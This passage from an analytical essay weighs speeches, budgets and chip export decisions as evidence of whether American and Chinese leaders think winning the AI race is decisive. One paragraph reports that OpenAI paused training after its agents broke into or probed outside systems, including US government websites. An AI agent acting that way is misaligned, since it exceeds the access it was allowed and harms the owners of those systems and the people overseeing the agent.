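| Permits and sites for data centres, chip factories and power | 7 | Open federal land to data centres |
| Export controls and their alignment with allies | 7 | Check the location of advanced chips |
| Electricity grid | 4 | Stop power stations from closing early |
| Export promotion | 1 | Sell complete packages of American AI abroad |
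| Everything else | 57 | Build scientific datasets |

None of the recommended actions mentions AGI or superintelligence. The closest is one recommendation, under "Advance the Science of AI", to invest in research that keeps America first in discovering "new and transformative paradigms". Another, listed under adoption, is to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. This suggests that officials worried about being surprised, as believers in the strong claim would, but governments also collect intelligence on rivals' aircraft and submarines, so it doesn't show that the officials believed the claim.

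By contrast, adoption and training account for 27 actions. *America's AI Action Plan* says that the bottleneck is often slow adoption by large organisations, not a shortage of models. The White House's web page for the plan adds that "it is the uses of technology" that ultimately create growth, jobs and scientific advances. Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument. American and Chinese official documents are much closer on this point than the usual contrast between a US race to superintelligence and a Chinese programme of adoption suggests.

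The number of bullet points on a topic is only a rough guide to its priority. Export promotion has one action in the plan, but Trump signed a separate order on it the same day. In the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), he wrote that AI will define economic growth, national security and competitiveness "for decades to come", which is almost exactly the middle claim. The plan doesn't mention AGI, partly because it covers only policies for "near-term execution". A government that expected AGI in five years could still begin with building permits, but it would have little reason to help everyone else obtain strong open models in the meantime.

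Officials risked very little by calling AI a race, and could benefit from doing so even if they didn't believe it, because their audience already agreed. The Hill reported in July 2025 that outside observers generally thought the administration wasn't exaggerating either the race or the importance of winning it. One observer it quoted, from the investment firm Wedbush Securities, called it an arms race.

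### Winning as market share

At the plan's launch, Sacks told reporters that the administration believed it was in an AI race and wanted the United States to win, according to AFP's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* (2025). In interviews that summer, he said he would judge the winner by market share. The United States would have won if most of the world ran American models on American chips a few years later, and lost if most of it ran Chinese models on Huawei chips.

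As in the software business, developers who learn to build on one company's chips and models tend to stay with them. Their purchases fund the next generation of products, and their habits become standards. A government that believes this has a reason to sell its technology widely, and Sacks used the argument to defend some chip sales to China. Someone who believes AI leadership is strategically decisive would say these sales arm an opponent. The disagreement is more about whether AI is an industry or a weapon than about China.

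Rubio described the goal in similar terms, though more dramatically. The White House (2025) quotes him in its announcement of the plan as calling victory "non-negotiable" and saying that the plan would ensure that the world "continues to run on American technology". So two of the three authors described success largely in terms of who supplies the world's technology.

A country can lead in model quality without leading in market share. American companies make the most capable models, but Chinese ones are more popular on OpenRouter. That marketplace probably isn't typical of the world, because its customers are developers who can easily switch to a cheaper model. If it were typical, the United States would be ahead in capability and behind on half of Sacks's scorecard. A leader who tracks market share rather than the date of the first AGI will still notice different dangers, starting with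 free Chinese models that are good enough for most customers.

Sacks also rejected the reasoning behind the strong claim. In an August 2025 post on X, he described a prediction that the leading model would improve itself, leave the others "in the dust" and soon become a "godlike superintelligence". He replied that the opposite was happening, with the leading models scoring similarly, companies repeatedly overtaking each other, and each model developing its own strengths. He concluded that the market would probably stay competitive.

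This is unusually good evidence of what a senior official believed, because Sacks set out the steps of the strong claim and said which one he thought had failed. His view was also convenient for him, since he came from venture capital and a competitive market with no imminent superintelligence gives the government little reason to regulate. His factual argument was reasonable in August 2025 but is weaker now, because American models have pulled further ahead of Chinese ones since the summer of 2026 and AI does a growing share of AI research. American companies still overtake one another, though, which is part of what he predicted.

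### Officials who expected AGI soon

Some of Biden's advisers had reached the opposite conclusion. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that extraordinarily capable AI systems would quite likely arrive during Trump's presidency. He disliked the term AGI because people define it so differently. He said that such systems would have profound economic, military and intelligence uses, and that keeping the lead was fundamental to American security. Buchanan had left office by then and was no longer promoting a programme, though he still had a reason to defend his record.

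Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave a similar warning in his last week in the job. Axios reported in January 2025 that he thought the next few years would determine both whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed. This is closer to the strong claim than anything in Biden's memorandum, because if the outcome depends on the next few years, a small delay could matter a great deal. But neither Sullivan nor Buchanan said that a rival who came second could never recover.

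Trump's officials disagree with each other more visibly. In May 2025 Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which American and Chinese companies race to automate AI research and lose control of the result. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous, he said he didn't know. He feared that if only the United States paused, Americans might end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. That fear makes sense only if a country could lose its independence by pausing briefly, which is close to the strong claim. Vance was thinking aloud about someone else's scenario, so the remark shows that he took the possibility seriously, but not that he expected it.

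Three months later, Sacks dismissed the same kind of scenario as a failed prediction. But Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, had backed a congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI before joining the administration. All of these men served the same president and could endorse the sentence "America must win the AI race". Sacks would have meant selling more chips and models than Huawei, while Helberg would have meant building AGI before China. The phrase may be so popular in Washington partly because it hides that disagreement.

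### The security strategies of 2025 and 2026

A National Security Strategy ranks a president's priorities across all of foreign policy, so it is a fairer test of AI's importance to him than a document about AI. In his December 2025 strategy, Trump says he wants American technology and standards to "drive the world forward", particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. The Action Plan gives a shortened version of this list. In a passage on defence, he names AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems as examples of fields that "will decide the future of military power". This supports the military half of the middle claim, but for a group of technologies rather than AI alone. Xi's speeches also list AI alongside much the same technologies.

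The Pentagon's AI strategy, a January 2026 memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, is more urgent. Hegseth wants an "AI-first" fighting force and expects AI to redefine warfare over the next decade. He told the armed forces to be able to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfectly aligned AI systems do not reliably do what their users intend.

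That last judgement suggests that Hegseth sincerely thinks speed matters. It is more informative than the slogans because he would have to answer for an accident. But the speed he wants is in adoption, with soldiers using models that companies have already released. An army could adopt AI fastest without its country inventing anything first. His strategy therefore fits the middle claim well but is little evidence of whether he expects AGI.

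By June 2026 the White House had become more willing to talk about danger. In an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump attributed American leadership in AI to talented companies and light regulation, but said that advanced AI also brings "new national security considerations" that require agencies to act together. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still refers to ensuring that the United States "continues to dominate globally". Concern about powerful models makes it somewhat more likely that officials expected rapid progress. As with Xi's remarks on loss of control, it does not show that they expected the leading country to win permanently.

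### Trump's own words and "super intelligence"

Speechwriters and advisers write most of the documents Trump signs, so his improvised remarks may reveal more about his own view. In June 2024, as a candidate, he discussed AI on the podcast of the wrestler Logan Paul, in a casual conversation where he had no AI policy to promote. He called AI powerful and alarming, and mentioned people who fear that it could take over the human race. He said that it was going to happen anyway, so America had to take the lead over China. The remark is decent evidence that he already thought of AI as both dangerous and a contest with China, but he did not say what the winner would get.

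At the Action Plan's launch in July 2025, Trump complained about the word "artificial", saying that he disliked artificial things and that the technology was really "genius". He recalled that he had once thought of breaking up the chip company Nvidia, before he knew what it did. The Nvidia story doesn't suggest that he had long regarded compute as the key to world power, though a president can believe in AI's importance without knowing the industry.

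Trump made his strongest statement at the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026. According to *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world* (Innocent, 2026), he began "Whoever wins AI", then corrected himself to "whoever wins SI, whoever wins Superintelligence wins". He added that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way. The phrase "dominate the world" appears in the headline but not in the quotations from Trump.

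Trump's correction shows that he had just decided to call all AI "super intelligence" and was not singling out superintelligence. Read literally, his sentence is nearly the strong claim, but with the old name restored it becomes "whoever wins AI wins", which could mean almost anything. He also promises to "keep" the lead, so he could presumably lose it.

*Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that in the same speech Trump refused to "stifle growth" of something he described as bigger than the Industrial Revolution, a bolder comparison than Xi made in Shanghai. Trump also rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and likened those who warn about it to those who warn about climate change. Many of the delegates would have preferred international rules, so he was not just pleasing his audience. But he has often attacked international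 regulation, including in areas where nobody expects a decisive winner, and the claim that the winner takes all gave him another argument against it.

Trump's dismissal of the warnings also seems inconsistent with the order he had signed in June. Kovac notes that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had recently called for more regulation and for "pacing" the technology. Someone who believed them about AI's power might be expected to take their warnings more seriously. Trump seems to have accepted their claim that AI will be enormous but rejected their warning that it might be hard to control, although he did say "we have to be careful".

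A week later, in an order of 29 September titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" or "SI". According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), he had said at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior". "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The order mentions no other consultation.

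The new term covers what US law already defines as AI, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, even an email spam filter. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. In November, Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts considered the term more aspirational than accurate. The change is therefore almost no evidence that Trump expects superintelligence in the usual sense. It also makes later evidence harder to interpret, because a 2027 federal document that promises American leadership in super intelligence may mean nothing more than a 2019 document that promised leadership in AI.

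Six technology executives, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, signed an accord with the administration on the same day. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. Some of the signatories expect superintelligence in the original sense. Their signatures don't show that Trump expects it too, since a company that depends on federal goodwill would probably accept whichever name he liked.

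In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The choice of Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it suggests that Trump sees AI as a security matter as well as an industry. But a task force of people who already work for the government costs very little to create, so a president who held only the weak claim could also have created it.

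## Calls for a Manhattan Project for AGI and what governments have spent

In November 2024, two years before Trump created his task force, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, proposed a far more expensive effort. It asked lawmakers to fund a Manhattan Project for AGI, named after the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Funding such a project would be good evidence that a government held the strong claim. Neither the US nor the Chinese government is known to have done so, but both have spent public money on AI, and the amounts help to show how seriously their leaders mean what they say.

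### The commission's recommendation

A Manhattan Project for AGI is the first of the ten key recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commissioners ask Congress to set up a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which they define as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains". They add that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That is close to superintelligence, so it isn't clear what would count as success.

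The commissioners wanted the executive branch to be able to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress normally funds agencies one year at a time, so longer contracts would have let the companies build with less fear that a later budget would cancel the work. The commissioners also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating", which the Pentagon reserves for a few top-priority programmes, such as nuclear missiles. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before all others, so the project could have got advanced chips ahead of any commercial customer. The commissioners did not estimate the cost of any of this.

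Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover" in AGI. He pointed out that the government had also relied on contracts with industry to build the atomic bomb and reach the Moon.

Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China and to make recommendations, which the commission has no power to carry out. All 12 members approved the 2024 report, but they voted on 32 recommendations at once, so the vote does not show that all 12 expected AGI to be decisive. The technology chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), is more restrained. It says that a country with a lead in "key technologies" will tip the balance of power and benefit economically far into the century, which is the middle claim applied to several technologies.

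### Objections and replies

Jacob Helberg, then a commissioner, told Reuters when the report came out that "China is racing towards AGI". The commissioners published no evidence for this. Their 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always where they recommend that the United States race to build it. They do describe China's wish to lead in AI, but that is a different and much better supported claim. They also received classified briefings that year, so they may have had evidence they could not publish.

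Kuiken also argued to Axios that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time, and should not rely on its intelligence agencies to notice. This argument for insurance doesn't require evidence of a Chinese project, but it would justify the same spending whatever China was doing. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union and supported a large build-up, before new intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

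When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. His answer is reasonable on who should control AGI, but it does not address whether anyone could control it.

The best-known objection to a Manhattan Project for AGI is *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Schmidt had earlier chaired the commission that urged the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, so he had no general objection to competing. The three argue that such a project wrongly assumes rivals would wait quietly while the United States built something that could dominate or destroy them.

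*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that rivals would intervene before a US Manhattan Project for AGI succeeded. China could steal the results, use cyberattacks to spoil the training of new models, or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres, which are too large to hide. The paper calls this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that the United States should accept that China can deter it in this way, deter China in return, and compete by other means, such as making more of its own chips.

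A defender of the commission could reply that Beijing might not notice how close a project was to success, and might not risk a war even if it did. The defender could add that private companies may provoke China just as much as a government project would, since a Chinese general who feared superintelligence would find little reassurance in a company owning the data centre. This second reply has some merit, but a public declaration that the government is racing would still make it harder for Beijing to assume that the work was ordinary business.

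This objection also makes it harder to infer leaders' beliefs from spending. A president who accepted the strong claim, and thought that Xi Jinping accepted it too, would have the most reason to fear Chinese sabotage. He might refuse to launch a Manhattan Project because he believed that AGI would be decisive.

### The commission's later reports

The commission has since given the idea less prominence. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) includes advice on chips, biotechnology, quantum computing and manufacturing, but no public recommendation for an AGI programme. One recommendation on advanced technology is classified and could repeat the proposal.

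The commissioners did propose a new national goal, "Quantum First" by 2030. They wrote that in quantum computing "first-mover advantage could yield irreversible strategic consequences", because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use. This is almost the strong claim, but about quantum computing rather than AI. They also said they presumed China was racing to build such a machine and was probably hiding its best work. Kuiken made a similar argument about AGI, which suggests that part of the 2024 recommendation came from a general fear of being surprised rather than from beliefs specific to AI.

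*Two Loops* (Luong, March 2026), by one of the commission's own analysts, describes China in a way that fits poorly with Helberg's claim. Luong writes that what China calls "general AI" aims at development goals such as higher manufacturing productivity, whereas AGI is about rivalling human thought. She argues that China expects to win through "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" rather than one breakthrough model, but leaves open whether Beijing prefers this strategy or adopted it because it lacks chips. Luong also expects the AI contest to shape the balance of power "for decades", which is the middle claim.

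By 2026 the commissioners were more interested in data. In August, Kuiken told Reuters that a national data strategy was "our most important recommendation", according to the Chinese news site Guancha. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), released on 18 November, has one chapter on how China collects and uses data and another on its attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's list of the main AI proposals among the report's 30 recommendations includes independent security tests for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses and a national data initiative, but no AGI project.

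### The Genesis Mission

Congress did not set up the programme that the commission wanted. The closest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. In the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), he says that America is in a race for "global technology dominance" in AI and calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

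The mission is meant to apply AI to science, and Trump does not mention AGI or superintelligence in the order. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, which have some of the world's fastest supercomputers and decades of research data. Trump told the department to combine the computers and data in one platform, where scientists could train models on scientific data and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate parts of their research. He gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

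The mission fits the middle claim much more closely than the strong one, since it uses AI to make all of American science more productive. It has some connection with the strong claim, because automated research is also the first step in the argument for an intelligence explosion, but automating the search for better battery materials does not automate the design of better AI. The mission's director, Darío Gil, calls it "a decade-long endeavor".

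The order specified no amount of funding and made the work "subject to the availability of appropriations", which is routine wording because presidents need Congress to fund their programmes. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion. Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that the government had chosen 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, mostly in computing power and access to their models.

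Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for a separate $1.2 billion budget for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Draft Senate legislation would allow at most about $468 million for work on the Genesis Mission across three of the department's offices. Gil told Wilkinson in November that "we are limited by funding".

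The rejection suggests that many legislators don't regard the mission as a new Manhattan Project, but it doesn't show that Trump cares little about AI. His request is better evidence of his own commitment, and $1.2 billion is a small request for something likened to the Manhattan Project.

The awards have also been fairly small. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reports a round of $159 million in October, along with $96 million for early-career researchers. The round brought the first year's total to 297 projects. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), officials called the field "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". Trump had renamed AI nine days earlier, so the label shows only that the department followed his instructions.

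### What a Manhattan Project would cost today

The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time. In a 2009 comparison of large federal programmes, Deborah Stine of the Congressional Research Service put this at $22 billion in 2008 dollars, which is roughly $35 billion now. But the economy was much smaller in the 1940s, so share of GDP better measures the sacrifice. Stine found that the project took about 0.4% of GDP in its most expensive year. The Apollo programme reached the same share in the 1960s.

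US GDP is now about $32 trillion, and 0.4% of that is about $130 billion a year. If federal agencies spent the entire $5 billion for the Genesis Mission in one year, that would be about 4% of the $130 billion. Trump's $1.2 billion request is less than 1% of it.

The United States spends public money on AI in other ways. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, but most of this was for drones and other vehicles, which the military would want even if it didn't expect AGI. Biden's CHIPS and Science Act provided $39 billion to subsidise chip factories. He signed it in August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, when a chip shortage had halted car production and officials were worried about relying on Taiwan. Both programmes help America to lead in AI, but people who hold only the weak claim could support them.

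The comparison with the 1940s is crude. Franklin Roosevelt's government was fighting a world war and feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so it was willing to spend more than any peacetime president would. But it spent 0.4% of GDP without knowing whether a bomb would work, so leaders today can't explain a small AGI budget by uncertainty about the technology alone.

### Chinese public money

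The largest Chinese figure comes from the state-owned Bank of China, which in January 2025 announced a five-year programme to support AI with 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion). ChinaTalk's Believer treats the announcement as proof of commitment, noting that several important ministries attended and that the bank's chairman, Ge Haijiao, called large models "a strategic pillar for ensuring national security". Ge also named computing centres among the bank's priorities.

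The Skeptic replies that the programme covers robots, low-flying aircraft, new materials and biomanufacturing as well as AI models, and that state banks prefer safe, mature technologies to speculative research. A more basic objection to calling the trillion yuan a sacrifice is that much of it will be loans, bonds and leases, which the bank expects to recover with interest, making it more like an investment in a profitable data centre than a wartime budget.

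The state has also put $47 billion into the third round of its national chip fund, known as the Big Fund. Chips matter for AI, but they also go into phones, cars and weapons. An earlier AI "megaproject" received only about $300 million, which the government divided among dozens of small research projects.

The table compares these programmes with the Manhattan Project. Its figures are based on a Chinese GDP of about 140 trillion yuan and on the chip fund spending its money over five years, which probably makes the fund's yearly figure too high.

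| Programme | Total | Rough amount per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | About $2 billion at the time | Not comparable | 0.4% |
| The same share of US GDP today | | $130 billion | 0.4% |
| Genesis Mission | Over $5 billion | At most $5 billion | 0.02% |
| Bank of China programme | $140 billion over five years | $28 billion | 0.14% |
| Third Chinese chip fund | $47 billion | $9 billion | 0.05% |

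The two Chinese programmes include loans and a great deal that isn't AI. If all of it counted as spending on AI, together they would come to almost half of the Manhattan Project's share of the economy. They are also about ten times as large as the Genesis Mission relative to the economy, although American and Chinese language about AGI would suggest that the American programme was larger. Because the Chinese total covers so much besides AI, the difference mostly shows that Beijing uses state finance for industry more readily than Washington does.

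These totals leave out help from local governments. According to Luong, Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, and Beijing subsidises the use of existing models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese AI, concluded that state policy and capital support a strategy of giving away open-weight models to make other countries dependent on them. The chairmen compare the danger with that of cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Even on the committee's account, China is paying for market share, which is also how David Sacks measured success.

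### What company spending can and can't show

Companies spend far more on AI than either government does. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI-related capital investments in 2025. That is more than 1% of US GDP, or nearly three times the Manhattan Project's peak share. The same analysts put spending by China's major cloud companies at under $40 billion, although Bank of America estimated that China's total could reach $98 billion.

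This private money is evidence of what executives and investors believe. It shows very little about what Trump or Xi believes, since neither decided to spend it and neither will personally lose it. OpenAI and its partners were to pay for Stargate, their plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres, although Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025.

However, a small public budget is weaker evidence that leaders doubt AI's importance when private investment is large. In 1942 no company would have built a uranium enrichment plant on its own, so the government had to pay. A president who holds the strong claim today could reasonably conclude that taxpayers don't need to add to the $350 billion of private investment. He could help more cheaply by speeding up building permits or by taking the companies' side in court, as the Justice Department did in 2026 when it backed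 OpenAI in a copyright case.

Low federal spending is therefore weak evidence against belief in the strong claim. Suppose, again for illustration, that 60% of presidents who believed it would leave most of the bill to companies, as would 85% of those who didn't. If we first put the chance that a president believes the claim at 30%, his small AI budget would lower it only to about 23%.

A government that expected AI to bring an irreversible military advantage would still have reason to pay for things that companies don't provide. Companies protect their models only as far as their business requires, but such a government would want them guarded against foreign spies and would want to decide who could use them. Roosevelt's government owned the plants and the bombs and kept the research secret. The US government has left frontier models in the hands of private companies, which sell access to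 them around the world. This arrangement is better evidence against the strong claim than the size of the Genesis Mission's budget.

Private investment is a weaker explanation for the apparent lack of a government AGI project in China than in the US. If Xi believed that the first country to build AGI would win permanently, the large gap in private investment between the two countries would be a reason for the state to step in. China did this with its "Two Bombs, One Satellite" programme, which gave it nuclear weapons and a satellite by 1970, when it was very poor. ChinaTalk notes that Xi praises that kind of mobilisation in general terms, but neither it nor The Wire China found a comparable project for AGI in 2025.

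Limited public spending therefore counts somewhat more against the strong claim about Chinese leaders than about American ones. But extra money can't easily buy China the chips that the United States refuses to sell, so its limited spending is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

### Delays to each country's own developers

Leaders who held the strong claim would also try not to slow their own country's developers, since a delay of a few months might decide the outcome. Both governments have accepted some delay, though neither has asked for much.

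Baidu had to wait to release its ERNIE chatbot in 2023 while China's internet regulator was still finishing its rules for generative AI. Some companies still waited several months for approval in early 2025, according to ChinaTalk. But the final rules were milder than the April 2023 draft, and they exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public, so the delays mainly affect sales rather than research. By mid-2025, the State Council had worked on a broader AI law for two years without producing one.

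Trump promised in September 2026 that his administration would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the AI industry's growth. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to speed two AI safety bills through Congress. Politicians who believe that leadership in AI is strategically decisive would act this way, but so would politicians who dislike regulating business.

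Federal officials have nevertheless investigated the leading developers. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. A year earlier, in the AI Action Plan, Trump's advisers had asked the agency to ensure that investigations begun under Biden did not unduly burden AI innovation. An investigation takes up executives' time and can force a company to change its products, but it does not usually stop research. Florida has gone much further by seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. But Florida's officials don't set national strategy, so their case is little evidence of what Trump believes.

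A better test came on 25 September 2026, when OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after its agents had broken into or probed outside systems, including US government websites. Anthropic and OpenAI had also pledged that month to slow the development of frontier AI. If Trump thought that a few months could permanently decide who led the world, he had a strong reason to press OpenAI to resume. His public response, four days later, was his accord with technology executives, in which their companies agreed to internal controls, oversight teams and outside auditors. If these measures affected the speed of development at all, they would slow it slightly. Trump may have objected to the pause in private, or thought that the American lead was large enough to withstand it. But his public response makes it less likely that he thought a few months' delay in reaching AGI could be decisive.

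## Chip export controls and chip purchases as evidence

Government AI budgets are hard to interpret because private companies pay for most of the work. Decisions about chips are better evidence of what leaders believe, since governments control the trade and every option requires them to give something up. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of these, and TSMC of Taiwan makes them with equipment from a few American, Dutch and Japanese firms. The US government can therefore limit how much computing power China gets.

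If the United States sells China chips, it helps its main rival build better models. If it refuses, American companies lose revenue, Beijing may retaliate, and Chinese chipmakers gain customers that Nvidia would otherwise have won. China's leaders must decide whether to allow the purchases. American chips would help Chinese developers now, but each purchase is a lost sale for Huawei and leaves China more exposed to the next American ban. Because both governments give something up whichever option they choose, their decisions are probably much better evidence of what they believe than speeches about winning the AI race.

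The table gives rough predictions of what someone holding each claim would do.

| Decision | Weak claim | Middle claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: sell China good but older chips | Yes, at the right price | Perhaps, if sales keep China using American technology | No |
| US: stop Chinese firms renting the best chips abroad | Only for military users | Yes, in time | Yes, at once |
| China: buy American chips on offer | Yes, if they are good value | Some, while protecting domestic makers | Yes, as many as possible |
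| China: withhold minerals | Yes, in a trade dispute | Yes, in a trade dispute | Yes, above all to obtain compute |

The last column assumes a leader who expects AGI within several years. A leader who believed that AGI would be decisive but that it was 30 years away could sell old chips today without much worry.

### Biden's controls

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies. He said this was no longer enough, and that America must maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. On 7 October the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. BIS gave mainly military reasons, including China's use of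 supercomputers to design weapons.

Someone who held only the weak claim might have blocked sales to the Chinese army but not to Alibaba. Biden's controls covered the whole country, which suggests that his advisers believed something stronger. But American officials also had a simpler reason for countrywide controls, because they doubted that they could stop civilian buyers in China from passing chips to the military. Sullivan's argument also fits the middle claim better than the strong one, since it was about several "foundational" technologies, including biotechnology and clean energy.

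Nvidia soon designed slightly weaker chips for China, the A800 and H800, which stayed within the limits. BIS took about a year to respond. Its new rule, in force from 17 November 2023, kept the China-wide licence requirement and changed how it measured chip performance, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. BIS also began to require licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters in China, so that a Chinese firm could not order through a foreign subsidiary. By then Chinese companies had bought many of the weaker chips. DeepSeek later said that it had trained the model behind its breakthrough on 2,048 H800s. A government that thought a few months might be decisive would probably have moved faster, although drafting export rules takes time and Nvidia had a strong incentive to keep designing chips around them.

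In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly, and blacklisted about 140 companies. The same month, Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told The Wall Street Journal that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand" and that spending on American innovation mattered more. Raimondo, who was in charge of the controls, evidently didn't expect them to give the United States a permanent lead.

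Biden's last measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, came closest to what the strong claim would justify. It would have required most of the world to get American permission to build large AI data centres. It also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone stealing the model needs to copy them. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving trustworthy countries access to American models and chips.

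The rule angered friendly governments, and Biden's willingness to do that suggests he saw AI as more than one important industry among several. The timing weakens this evidence, because his administration issued the rule in its final week and set 15 May 2025 as the date for complying with most of it, which left his successor to deal with nearly all the resulting problems. That month, Donald Trump's administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

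### Trump and the H20

In April 2025 the Trump administration tightened the controls. It told Nvidia that the company would need a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits, because the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and materials it could no longer use. In July, the company announced that the government had promised to grant the licences.

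Officials gave several reasons for the reversal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC on 15 July that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". He also linked the sales to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip" in the trade talks. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such chip sales in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

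None of these reasons depends on a view about AGI. Trump called the H20 "obsolete", and a president who held the strong claim might still have allowed the sale of a chip he thought could not help China much. The decision alone is only modest evidence that Trump does not hold that claim. Stronger evidence is that officials treated the chip as something to trade for magnets or cash.

### H200 sales for a 25% cut

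Trump went further on 8 December 2025, announcing on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China and that 25% would go to the United States. By the measure in the export rules, the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power. Trump said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, and stressed that Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips were not part of the deal.

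The formal rule took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously refused such sales by default but would now judge each application on its merits, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Sellers had to certify that American customers had enough chips, have the products tested in the United States, and guard against unauthorised remote use. China could receive no more than half the volume sold to US customers. In the rule, BIS (2026) still described its objective as maintaining "the United States' technological superiority".

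A House committee report made public in November found that by 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, according to the Associated Press story *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (PBS News, 2026). That was about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had requested, but enough to fill almost nine of the 100,000-chip clusters that American companies were building in early 2025. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. Not all of the approvals led to sales. Nvidia says it made only "limited shipments", and in mid-November it stopped sending H200s to China.

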